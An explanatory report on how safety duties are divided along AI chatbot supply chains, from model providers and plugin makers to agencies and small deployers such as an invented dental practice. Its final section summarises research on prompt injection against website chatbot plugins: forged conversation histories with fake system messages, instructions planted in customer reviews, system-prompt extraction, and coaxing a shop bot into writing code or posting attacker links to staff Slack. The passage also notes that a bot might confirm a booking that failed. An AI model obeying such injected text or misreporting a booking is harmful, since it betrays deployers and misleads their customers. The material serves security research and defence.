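# Safety responsibility in long chains of AI integrators, from model provider to small deployer

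## Who stands between an AI model and the people who use it?

Most organisations that offer the public an AI chatbot did not build the AI. A few companies train large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text in reply, and sell access to them over the internet. Other firms build that access into products, others install and configure those products, and a shop, clinic or charity then offers the result to its customers. This arrangement is usually called the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network of organisations and the relationships between them that matter to developing or deploying AI. In the paper's terms, one organisation is upstream of another when it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on.

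Safety responsibility in a chain of AI integrators means preventing, detecting and correcting the harm an AI system can cause. A company that builds and runs the whole system is clearly responsible for all of this. In a chain of six or seven companies, each controls only part of the system and sees only part of what happens, and it takes time to work out who is responsible for what.

In an invented example, a dental practice has a website that runs on WordPress, a content management system (CMS) for building and running a site without writing code. The practice leaves the site's upkeep to a local web agency, which charges a monthly fee. It asks the agency for a tool to answer patients' questions out of hours and book appointments. The agency installs a chatbot plugin, an add-on that gives the site a new function, and the bot is live by the end of the afternoon.

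### The parts of the chain

The model provider trains the model and supplies it, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The plugin maker and the agency are both integrators, which stand between the model provider and the practice and turn a general model into a particular product. The practice is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. (The EU AI Act defines its own legal roles, which do not match these one for one.) The site already used its CMS and its host, the company whose servers it runs on, before the chatbot was added, and neither the CMS's developers nor the host chose to add it.

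On a phone, an app developer takes the plugin maker's place, often with a wrapper app, which mainly passes users' messages to another company's model. An app store controls which apps users can install.

| Link | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | The text of each request and the account that pays for it | The model, the usage rules, the account's access |
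| Plugin maker | The developer of the chatbot plugin | All conversations or none, depending on the design | The plugin's code, default instructions and updates |
| CMS | WordPress | The plugins in its directory, but no conversations | Where keys sit, and the rules of the plugin directory |
| Host | The firm that rents out the server | Files, database and traffic, if it looks | The server's software, and whether the site stays online |
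| Agency | The local web firm | Whatever its logins open, often the whole site | The choice of plugin, the instructions, the settings |
| Deployer | The dental practice | The chat logs, if someone opens them | The facts on the site, and the decision to have a bot |
| End user | The patient | The chat window | Their own messages |

In this chain, different parties have knowledge of the business and control over the AI system. The receptionist at the dental practice would immediately spot a wrong answer about aftercare, but may not know that the logs exist. The model provider can retrain the model, but doesn't know what the practice charges for a crown.

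### A message through the practice's own account

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* and found two designs for sending a message to the model. The seven WordPress plugins use a site-key design, in which the website itself calls the model through an account that the site's owner pays for. The other ten, which work on any website, use an intermediary design, in which a commercial company calls the model on the site's behalf.

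AI Engine, a WordPress plugin from Meow Apps, follows the site-key design and contains no model of its own. In Meow Apps' *Your First Chatbot*, the owner opens an account with OpenAI, adds money to it, generates an API key and pastes the key into the plugin's settings. An API key is a secret string that identifies the customer who is calling a model and will be billed for it, so anyone who has the key can spend that customer's money. If the agency opened the account in its own name, the practice doesn't see the bill and can't cancel the key.

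WordPress 7.0 added a settings page for such keys, with ready-made entries for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to WordPress (2026), the software looks for a key first in the server's environment variables, then in a constant in the site's code, and last in the site's database, where keys are stored unencrypted. Putting a key in either of the first two places normally requires server access, which the agency or the host has and the practice probably does not.

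Suppose a patient writes at nine in the evening that a crown has come off and asks to come in on Thursday. The browser sends the message to the practice's website, which runs on the host's server. The plugin's code then builds a request there, and the patient's message may be the smallest part of it.

The model's input begins with the system prompt, the instructions that an integrator or deployer gives the model before the user writes anything. The practice's system prompt might set the bot's tone, limit it to appointments and general questions, and tell it to send anyone with heavy bleeding to an emergency line. Somebody at the agency either wrote this prompt or left the plugin's default in place.

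The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so something else has to store the conversation so far. Kaya and colleagues found that some plugins keep it on a server and some use a storage feature of the model provider. Eight of the 17 plugins leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with every new message.

The chatbot also needs the practice's own information, such as prices and parking arrangements, which a general model does not include. This is usually supplied through retrieval. Software copies the text of the site's pages and cuts it into fragments, then finds the fragments that best match each question and adds them to the request. The searchable store often belongs to another company, most commonly OpenAI or the database service Pinecone. Some plugins instead add a whole document to the request, or use the site's text to adjust the model itself (fine-tuning).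 Retrieval supplements what the model learned in training but does not replace it. The plugin page for Meow Apps' *AI Engine* warns owners that they can steer the conversation towards their own content but cannot completely block the model's built-in knowledge. A patient who asks about painkillers may therefore get an answer that does not come from anything the practice wrote.

The plugin attaches the API key and sends the whole package to OpenAI. If the question was about parking, text comes back and the plugin displays it. An appointment takes longer because the model has no direct access to the practice's diary and needs tool use. The request lists functions the model may call, and the model can reply with the name of one and the details to fill in, such as a date. Meow Apps' *Function Calling Overview* explains that the website's server, not the model, runs the function and returns the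 output, and the model continues from there. So the model requests Thursday's free slots, the server fetches them, the bot offers 10.20 or 15.40, and the patient picks one. The model then calls a second function, and the practice's own server writes the booking in the diary, based on text that the model provider's computers produced.

By now the conversation exists in at least two places. AI Engine stores data only on the site's own server, and Meow Apps makes the site owner responsible for protecting it. OpenAI, the model provider, also keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and replies. By default it keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Some of its storage features hold conversations until the customer deletes them. A customer can apply to have content left out of the abuse logs, but OpenAI has to approve the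 application, and a four-chair dental practice seems unlikely to apply.

Several parties can switch this bot off. The practice or the agency can deactivate the plugin, whoever controls the OpenAI account can cancel the key, the host can take the site down, and OpenAI can close the account. The bot can also stop working without anyone intending it. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites in September 2024, they found 69 visible chatbots of the site-key design, and 30 of them did not work. In 13 cases the OpenAI account had run out of quota, and in two the bot was still set to use a retired model. An owner who does not notice for weeks that the chatbot has stopped working is also unlikely to notice when a working one gives bad advice.

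Meow Apps, the plugin maker, tells users that problems with content, which would include bad advice from the bot, mostly come from the AI models. In its disclaimer, the company rejects responsibility for losses from the plugin or from AI-generated content, and leaves the owner to comply with the AI service's rules and the law.

### The same message through an intermediary

Chatbase, a company that sells chatbots for businesses, uses the intermediary design. The agency copies a chatbot ID into the settings page of Chatbase's WordPress plugin, and the plugin embeds a bot that Chatbase hosts. The patient's message goes from the browser to Chatbase, which calls the model. The practice needs no API key and buys message credits instead. Chatbase's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek under one pricing scheme, in which more expensive models use more credits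 per reply. Changing model provider only requires picking another model in Chatbase's settings. The model provider's customer is Chatbase, and the provider can learn about the dental practice only from the text it receives.

The agency edits the system prompt in the intermediary's dashboard, so in principle the practice's side still writes it, but much of the wording comes from elsewhere. Kaya and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin in their sample, which follows the intermediary design, and extracted the chatbots' system prompts from 219 of them. About 76% of these prompts were minor variations on stock templates from the plugin maker or other sources. The sample covers a single plugin, and sites whose prompts could not be extracted may have had more careful ones. Even so, a typical small deployer's bot most likely runs on instructions written by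 someone who has never heard of the business.

Booking works much as before, except that the intermediary supplies the connection. With Chatbase's tool for Cal.com, an online booking calendar, the bot reads the open slots, the patient chooses one in the chat, and the tool adds the appointment to the calendar. Chatbase's customer, here the agency, describes when the bot should use the tool. Chatbase also advises customers to instruct the bot to check the result before it tells anyone that a booking went through. If the agency omits that instruction, the bot could confirm a booking that failed, and the patient could turn up without an appointment.

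In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced such tools, Kaya and colleagues counted 144 chatbots on that plugin with tools switched on. The most common ready-made tools were web search, used by 43 chatbots, and the appointment service Calendly, used by 40. Another 42 ran tools that the site's own developers had made, for jobs such as order tracking.

The intermediary now holds the record of the conversation. Chatbase, which runs the service, keeps every conversation indefinitely unless the customer deletes it or closes the account, and stores its data on Amazon's cloud servers. The customer's staff can search a year of conversations, filter for answers with a low confidence score, correct a wrong reply so the bot gets it right next time, and pause the bot for a user who abuses it. They can also cap the bot's credits or delete it. Chatbase and the model provider can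 each stop the bot too. If the model provider does so, it affects every customer on that model at once.

The intermediary design also keeps more bots running. In the 2024 spot-check, only 7 of 93 visible chatbots of this type failed to answer, against 30 of 69 that relied on the site's own key. Kaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the intermediary managing access to the model. This helps a practice without technical staff, but the design also gives one more company a lasting copy of what patients wrote about their teeth, and perhaps about their medication.

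### Agents that work on the site itself

AI traffic can come from agents as well as patients. Agents are models that carry out tasks over several steps, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets them operate external software. A WordPress site with AI Engine installed can let agents write and edit posts and moderate comments. With the paid version, they can also install plugins, query the database and manage a shop's orders and customers. Meow Apps advertises that one person can connect several sites and manage them all by conversation, which would suit an agency with forty clients and two employees. An agent with these permissions can affect more people than a chatbot that misinforms one patient at a time, because it can alter the site that all patients read, including the pages from which the chatbot retrieves its answers.

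A site's chatbot can also call MCP servers that other companies operate, to fetch data or use a service. OpenAI treats those servers as third parties and notes that their own retention policies apply to any data they receive. Each connection adds a link to the chain, and the agency can add one from a settings page without the practice knowing.

### What the map of the chain leaves out

Cen and colleagues have tried to chart the whole AI supply chain from public documents. They started with 36 model providers and searched Google for each name with words such as "partnership", "agreement", "investment" and "licensing", month by month from November 2022. They then ran each page through a language model twice to extract pairs of organisations, the type and direction of their relationship, and the evidence for it. By October 2026 this had yielded over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations.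 Filtering, which included removing organisations that appeared fewer than three times, left 4,520. The extraction seems sound. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 matched their source on every point, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could no longer be checked.

Among companies in the network, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of all recorded ties. The part of the network that concerns models contains 1,204 companies, but its ties are as concentrated as if about 28 firms shared them equally. These figures count reported relationships, not revenue, which Cen and colleagues think is probably even more concentrated. However, the searches began with large model providers, which makes those firms appear more central.

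That starting point also explains why the map shows fewer organisations towards the small-deployer end. The search terms pick up announced deals, and a dental practice that installs a plugin does not announce it. The searches were also run in English, from a San Francisco location, and could not reach private contracts. The three-appearance rule would most likely have excluded any small business that the searches did find. When Cen and colleagues ranked well-documented organisations from upstream to downstream, the most downstream were US federal agencies, the US military, Uber and Salesforce, all of which have staff to review contracts. Kaya and colleagues instead searched the code of public web pages for traces of just 17 plugins and found more than 10,000 chatbot sites, which is more than the total number of organisations on the map.

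## Why do safety duties weaken along the chain, and how could they be divided?

In the dental practice's chain, the company that knows about a safety problem is often not the one that can fix it. The plugin maker may learn that its chatbot recommends painkiller doses when a patient asks twice, but only the agency edits the instructions on the practice's site. If the agency never hears about the problem, or assumes someone else is handling it, the chatbot keeps recommending doses.

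The weakening of safety duties along the chain is a case of the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that online services have made the problem harder. When a firm rents a component as a service, the supplier keeps control of it, and typically nobody controls the whole chain. They use "accountability" to mean that a company has to explain its actions to a body that can impose consequences, which only works if that body can find the right company.

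### What each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved, or what they do, the accountability horizon. A company may understand little about firms only one or two steps away. The practice deals with the agency and the agency deals with Chatbase, so the practice may never learn whose model answers its patients.

Companies downstream can inherit a fault without knowing it. If a model is biased, every application that relies on it inherits the bias, and these companies may notice only when the application behaves oddly. Even then, they may struggle to trace the source. Testing each component separately isn't enough, because a guarantee that holds for one component can fail when someone combines it with others. The chain can also change from one message to the next, for example when a patient asks about parking and then makes a booking.

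Bad answers are also hard to trace because different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. If the bot tells a patient that a lost crown can wait a month, the advice might come from the model's training, an outdated page on the site or a careless line in the system prompt.

The system prompt can contain base instructions from the model provider in addition to the intermediary's template and the agency's rules. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that most of these parties see only their own contribution, and the end user sees none of the prompt.

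Neumann and colleagues tested whether a hidden layer matters by giving six commercial models the same information about a person's demographic group, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They used 50 group descriptions. All six models wrote more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. When the models ranked people for scarce resources, the system prompt could also shift the rankings further from the baseline. An agency that adds a line about the practice's typical patients could therefore change the bot's behaviour in a way the plugin maker never tested. However, the experiment changed only where one piece of information appeared and did not combine prompts from several companies, so it can't show how often their instructions conflict.

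A company could still pass on some of what it knows to the others in the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, think firms hold back information about risks mostly to protect commercial secrets. In other cases a firm doesn't know that it has created a risk, or the risk only arises when two firms' technologies are combined.

A long chain can lose most safety warnings even when each hand-off usually succeeds. Suppose a warning must pass from the model provider to an intermediary, then to a plugin maker, the agency, the practice's manager and finally the receptionist. If each of these five hand-offs independently has an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the warning reaches the receptionist about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Making one hand-off perfect raises this only to 41%. For the warning to arrive nine times in ten, each hand-off would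 have to succeed about 98% of the time. Cutting the chain to two hand-offs raises the chance to 64% without anyone becoming more careful. A notice shown directly on the practice's own screen may therefore do more good than a campaign to make every firm forward warnings.

### Why each company leaves safety to another

Even when a warning reaches someone, that person may think someone else should act on it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Software engineers split large programs into modules so that each team can ignore the details of other teams' work. The interviewees often treated harm in the same way. They agreed that it existed but thought the people working on another module should deal with it.

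One interviewee, whose work was far from any end user, compared his role to making pipe-making equipment. A customer might use the pipe for gun barrels, he said, but he didn't make the gun. Another interviewee built translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who deploys the service. In the dental chain, that client is the practice, which has nobody who could test a language model for bias.

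Engineers closer to the customer saw more of the possible harms and had more say over who could buy. But the technical lead at a virtual-reality company was relieved that programme managers kept him out of conversations with customers. Such divisions exist within firms as well as between them. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of conditions under which nobody answers for harm from AI, treats the two as separate problems, and a chain of seven companies can have both.

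The interviews also contain counterexamples. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically, and one team quietly put off a project to track garment workers until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus did their 27 interviews before ChatGPT existed and recruited partly through their own contacts. The interviews can therefore help explain how engineers reason about responsibility, but not how common each view is among today's plugin makers.

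Economists had already explained why careful people might still produce too little safety together. One reason is that buyers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, a problem George Akerlof analysed in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars. Suppose, with made-up prices, that a safe plugin costs its maker $12 a month to supply and an unsafe one costs $6. A practice would pay $15 a month for a plugin it knew was safe and $7 for one it knew was unsafe. If half the plugins on sale are safe and the practice can't tell which, it will pay at most the average, $11. Makers of safe plugins would then lose at least $1 a month on each one, so they leave the market, even though the practice would have covered their costs if it could tell which plugins were safe.

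Akerlof named guarantees, brands and licensing as possible remedies. Several engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed expected a reputation for responsible AI to win customers. Their expectation seems more plausible when the customer is a bank that employs people to check the claim.

Sharing losses can also discourage a company from running a safety check, even when it knows exactly what to do. Suppose a check costs $300 and prevents an expected loss of $1,000. If five companies share the loss equally, whichever one runs the check spends $300 to save itself $200. Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* showed more generally that when nobody can observe individual effort and the members divide the whole result among themselves, no division gives all of them the right incentive. An outsider could solve this by making each member face the full loss whenever the joint result falls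 short. In a chatbot chain, that would mean charging five firms $1,000 each for a $1,000 loss, and repeated charges might put a two-person agency out of business. Patients also bear some of the harm, which gives the companies even less reason to prevent it.

How much free riding harms safety depends on how the companies' efforts combine, as Hal Varian showed in 2004 in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If only the total effort matters, as when several firms read chat logs for bad answers, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work in Varian's basic model. If the least careful firm determines the result, as when several firms hold copies of one API key, the firm with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of care for all, and each extra firm makes the system less reliable. Sometimes one good effort is enough, as when a single filter catches a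 dangerous answer even if every other firm missed it. A chain can therefore benefit from having more firms read logs and fewer hold keys.

### Licence terms that disappear on the way

Cen and colleagues note that researchers have theorised about AI supply chains more than they have documented them. Licences are a useful exception, because a researcher can read the terms before and after a hand-off. Many models are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and developers build them into applications whose code they publish on GitHub. Some licences written for AI models restrict what users can do with them, for example by banning military use. "Licence drift" is the loss of such obligations as a model moves downstream.

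Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They analysed the structure of the code to confirm that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This gave them about 136,000 projects that used about 7,000 models. For each project and model it used, they checked the two licences against a table of which licences are compatible.

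Of 362,424 links, 35.5% broke the upstream terms, nearly always because the model's licence was restrictive and the project's was permissive, meaning it had few conditions. That percentage includes links from models that had few restrictions to begin with, so sorting the links by the model's licence shows more clearly how seldom restrictions survive.

| Licence on the model | Main condition | Projects with the same type of licence |
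|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | Limits on use, which later products must carry forward | 0.4% |
| Share-alike | Modified versions keep compatible terms | 1.7% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Copyleft | Anything derived from it keeps compatible terms | 25.3% |
| Permissive | Mainly credit to the author | 91.9% |

The 35.5% depends heavily on the compatibility table, which Jewitt and colleagues extended to cover AI-specific licences. With the European Commission's table, which was designed for ordinary software, the figure falls to 3.2%. A missing licence also does not necessarily mean a broken rule, because a project may contain only a line of code that downloads the model, and its developer may respect the model's terms without repeating them. The study measures well whether the next person to pick up the project would learn that the terms exist. For 86.4% of the conflicts,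 the developers could have chosen a licence that satisfied the upstream terms.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, avoids the argument about compatibility. The researchers started only from models that came with a full licence text and a copyright notice, and looked for that notice in the applications. They found it in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. They searched for the exact words, so even a slightly reworded notice would count as missing, but rewording seems unlikely to explain nearly 2,000 missing notices.

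Developers were much better at documenting licences for their own code. About 74% of the permissively licensed applications had complete licence documents for it, which fits the habit of looking after one's own module. Much of the licence information also never entered the chain, since only 3.2% of 4,077 permissively labelled models had both the licence text and a notice to pass on. Licences also drift before a model reaches any application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how developers adapt models from one another on Hugging Face and found that licences tend to become less restrictive.

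Developers might take more care over a warning that patients could be hurt than over a copyright notice. But copying a notice takes almost no effort, and the licence requires it. The 0.8 in the earlier calculation looks high compared with 5.75%.

### Rival principles for dividing the duties

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that society should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The cost of an accident should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply.

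To apply the rule to a plugin, suppose a faulty one runs on 7,600 sites (the costs here are invented). If the vendor's developer repairs it in 40 hours at $100 an hour, the repair costs $4,000, or 53 cents a site. If each site instead pays an agency for half an hour at $60 an hour, the repair costs $30 a site, or $228,000 in total. The sites would still have to install the vendor's new version, which adds $38,000 at five minutes a site and the same $60 an hour, unless the update installs itself.

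Now suppose the fault would cost each site $10 on average, or $76,000 in all. No site will spend $30 to avoid losing $10. The vendor could prevent the whole loss for $4,000, but if it bears only 2% of the damage, or $1,520, it has no financial reason to do so. Calabresi's rule would make the vendor bear the full $76,000, and the vendor would then make the repair.

Which party should act depends on the fault. If the bot gives the wrong opening hours, the practice can correct the page in a minute, while the vendor has no way of knowing that anything is wrong. The rule therefore allocates particular precautions and doesn't imply that vendors should do everything. Someone also has to estimate the costs, and the answer is less obvious when an accident can be avoided only if two parties both take care. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later asked instead who is best placed to weigh the costs and act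 on the result, which counts against giving the duty to a party that could act cheaply but knows nothing of the danger.

Lawyers who write about AI tend to combine several principles to divide responsibility. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) argues that a company should carry more responsibility the more it controls a system's design or use, the better it can foresee a harm, the more it gains from the AI, and the more expertise and money it has to prevent the harm. Teichmann argues that applying these principles together avoids giving companies tasks they cannot do, while preventing them from shifting blame to one another.

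That works when the principles all point to the same party, but for the painkiller advice they point to different ones. The model provider has the most capability and can foresee in general that people will ask a chatbot about medicines. The agency controls the instructions. The practice has little capability but can best foresee this particular question, because it treats patients in pain. All three benefit. Teichmann suggests settling unclear cases by asking who controls the relevant part of the system and is capable of fixing it, which in effect ranks control and capability above foreseeability and benefit. By that test, the agency would be responsible for the instructions and the model provider for the model's underlying tendency to give doses.

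Reed and colleagues propose a slightly different set: contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. This replaces benefit with contribution, meaning a company's part in creating the risk. They would keep the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, and include its suppliers in the assessment where they helped create the risk. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such organisations, funded the research. The main conclusion suits a supplier, though the call to regulate suppliers as well does not. Reed and colleagues also have in mind banks and online platforms with compliance departments, and it's doubtful that a four-chair practice could fill the same role.

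Basing responsibility on what a company knows is awkward because the company can choose to know less. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors carefully produces evidence a regulator can use against it, while one that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance. A rule that holds companies responsible for what they know would therefore also need to cover what they could easily have found out, for instance by reading the chat logs.

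### What happens when regulators pick one party

*Fine-Tuning Games*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, uses game theory to study the division of duties. In its model, a generalist builds an AI model to a certain level and a domain specialist adapts it for a particular market. Each pays for its own work, and they bargain over how to share the revenue. Depending on its costs and share, the specialist may improve the model, sell it unchanged and free-ride on the generalist's work, or stay out of the market.

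Their 2025 paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, adds safety and a regulator. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, then the generalist invests, and then the specialist does. The main result is that a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can leave the final product less safe than having no rule.

A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces the effect. It leaves out performance and fixes the revenue split at half each. Suppose each unit of safety adds $4 to revenue, so each company receives $2, and supplying e units costs a company e² dollars. Each company stops at one unit, because beyond that point additional safety would cost it more than the $2 per unit it receives. Total safety is 2 units, and each company earns $4 − $1 = $3.

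Next, the regulator orders the specialist to bring total safety to at least 1.6 units, which is less than the two companies already achieve. Even so, the generalist can now do nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 1.6 units. The generalist then collects half of $6.40, or $3.20, at no cost. Without the rule, doing nothing would have earned it only $2, because the specialist would have stopped at one unit. The specialist's profit falls to $0.64, which is still better than leaving the market.

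| Rule | Generalist's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Total safety | Profits (generalist, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3.00, $3.00 |
| Specialist must bring the total to 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $3.20, $0.64 |
| Each must supply at least 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $4.00, $4.00 |

The last row corresponds to the 2025 paper's other main finding, that strong enough rules on both companies can leave both better off. Each company would accept the higher cost if it were sure the other would do the same, and the rules provide that assurance.

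In this example, a minimum backfires only if it is between 1.5 and 2. A lower one changes nothing, and one slightly above 2 raises safety. The backfire also occurs only if companies have some reason to invest in safety before any rule exists. If small deployers can't recognise a safe plugin, as in Akerlof's market, revenue hardly depends on safety and companies make little voluntary effort that a weak rule could displace, so even a low minimum would probably help. The danger seems greater where large customers already inspect what they buy.

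*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2025) examines whether to regulate downstream developers, meaning those who fine-tune or otherwise modify a general model. The case for regulating them is that they can add capabilities or remove safeguards, which can make rules on the original developer ineffective. But they are numerous and varied, and their number is growing fast, so a regulator would struggle to supervise them all. The burden could also deter small firms from useful work.

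Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that regulators will have to require upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They think direct rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Guidance and clearer liability law are gentler options. This order of priority seems sensible for plugins too, provided the upstream company can see or block the change. A model provider can refuse to fine-tune a model on dangerous material, but it can't easily tell that an agency has deleted the line about heavy bleeding from the system prompt.

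Contracts can impose some duties on suppliers further up the chain without a new regulator. Reed and colleagues give the example of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which requires financial firms to make sure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments and give access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A small deployer such as a dental practice lacks that leverage, and Cobbe and colleagues note that AI services generally give smaller clients a standard contract.

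### Four tests for a control

The principles conflict less when applied to a single control, such as an update, a filter or a line in the system prompt, than when applied to a whole company's responsibility. Four questions cover most of what matters for a single control.

1. Who can carry it out? A duty achieves nothing if the company that holds it lacks the access, the skill or the legal right to act.
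2. Who has the knowledge? If this is a different party, the control also needs a way to move the information, preferably in one step.
3. What does it cost per site? The figure should include the time that deployers and agencies spend, as well as the vendor's bill.
4. How many deployments does it cover? A measure that reaches every site by default has an advantage over a better one that each owner has to discover.

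An instruction that tells the chatbot to send patients with heavy bleeding to an emergency line is a good test case. The plugin maker can put it in the default system prompt with almost no work per site, and it will reach every new site that keeps the default. But the receptionist knows the practice's out-of-hours number and the plugin maker doesn't. The arrangement that takes the least work is probably a template with an empty field for the number and a chatbot that won't start until someone at the practice fills it in.

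## Do a model's safeguards survive the plugin?

A deployer can use the system prompt to instruct the model to refer patients with heavy bleeding to an emergency number, but this only helps if the model still follows the instruction when other text in the request contradicts it. Prompt injection is text from a user or a web page that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of the deployer's. Model providers train their models to resist it, but the training relies on how the plugin labels each piece of text, and many plugins label it incorrectly.

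### How a model ranks instructions

A request to a model consists of messages, each labeled with a role. In a typical chatbot, the system message holds the deployer's instructions, user messages hold what the visitor typed, and assistant messages hold the bot's earlier replies. Tool messages hold what outside software returned, such as search results or a list of free appointments. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a way of training models to give system instructions more authority than user messages or tool output.

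OpenAI has since added a developer role, for the company that builds the app, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule in exact form. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply belongs to both sets
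- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with everything above it, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose the practice's system prompt limits the bot to dental matters. The bot will still answer in Polish if a patient asks, since a reply can be about dentistry and in Polish. It won't write a computer program for a visitor, because no reply could satisfy both that request and the system prompt.

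The rule applies to messages as they are labeled, even if the labels are wrong. If a plugin passes on a visitor's words as a system message, a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly should obey them.

### Seventeen plugins and 10,417 websites

The best evidence on how plugins handle these labels comes from a study by Kaya and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They searched the WordPress plugin directory for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, only generated content, would not run on their test site or could not use a site's own text, which left seven. They found ten more that work on any website through search engines and comparison articles. They left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which cost more and which they considered less prone to these faults.

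The researchers searched for traces of these plugins in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found them on 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition, which covers 38.3 million domains, and on 17,474 in the April 2025 edition. The sites included those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports.

A trace doesn't prove that a chatbot works. In the spot-check of 200 sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. At that rate, the August list would contain about 6,500 working chatbots. The search also missed some, because platforms such as Wix often build AI into general chat features that leave no distinctive trace.

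### Forged conversations

Eight of the plugins keep the conversation in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can alter it before the browser sends it back. Kaya and colleagues found that none of the eight checked the returned conversation against what the visitor and the bot had actually written. A visitor could therefore rewrite the bot's earlier replies and, on seven of the eight, insert new system messages. These eight plugins ran on about 8,000 of the sites.

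The researchers used this fault to extract system prompts from live chatbots on the most popular plugin. Only 1% of the bots complied when asked directly for the prompt, but 56% complied when the researchers forged a message with the system label, and 55% when the forged message had the assistant label. A dental practice would lose little if its system prompt leaked, but the jump from 1% to over half shows how much the bots' resistance depended on the label.

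A site owner would have had trouble noticing any of this. None of the eight plugins showed forged messages in its dashboard, where the owner reads past chats. A receptionist who read the chat log there would find an ordinary question followed by a strange answer. For three of the plugins, the forged messages did appear in the model provider's logs, which the holder of the API key can open.

### Strangers' reviews with the shop's authority

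An attacker can also leave instructions for the model on the website itself. Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from a site's pages so that the bot can answer questions about them. When Kaya and colleagues tried these plugins on test pages, the plugins collected all the visible text, including customers' reviews and comments as well as the owner's product descriptions. Instructions in a review can therefore reach the model whenever another customer asks about that product, until someone removes the review and updates the bot's stored text.

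Under the instruction hierarchy, text from a web page belongs in the tool role, which has the least authority. Only one of the 15 plugins put it there, and that one relied on a retrieval service that OpenAI runs. Three used the user role and four the assistant role. The other seven inserted it with system authority, so that a stranger's review ranked equally with the shop's own instructions. (For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers couldn't see the labels and had to ask a test chatbot which role the text came from. They repeated the question for five products and took the majority answer, so these classifications are less certain.)

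To find out how many real shops were exposed, the researchers randomly picked 100 that had a working chatbot on the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 bots why a particular customer had complained, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. The true number is probably higher, since some bots refused to discuss customers and each got at most five questions. The researchers planted nothing and found no sign that anyone else had, so the test measures how many shops an attacker could reach, not how many have been attacked.

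### How much the label matters

For a controlled comparison, Kaya and colleagues built their own copy of a shop chatbot, using 35 product pages from a water bottle company. They ran it on 11 models, five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. They tried three attacks. The first tried to extract the system prompt. The second asked for a computer program, because a chatbot that complies would let strangers use the shop's AI account as a free coding assistant. The third targeted a tool that posts a note in the staff's Slack, a workplace chat service, when a customer mentions certain topics. The aim was to make it post a link chosen by the attacker in a channel that the whole company reads.

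They repeated each attack with three system prompts. The loose one told the bot to act as a sales agent, the strict one also forbade tasks outside that role, and the strictest named coding among the forbidden tasks. The first two followed templates common on live sites. They ran each combination ten times per model.

| Attack | System prompt | Success with system label | With assistant label | With user label |
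|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 54% | 41% | 28% |
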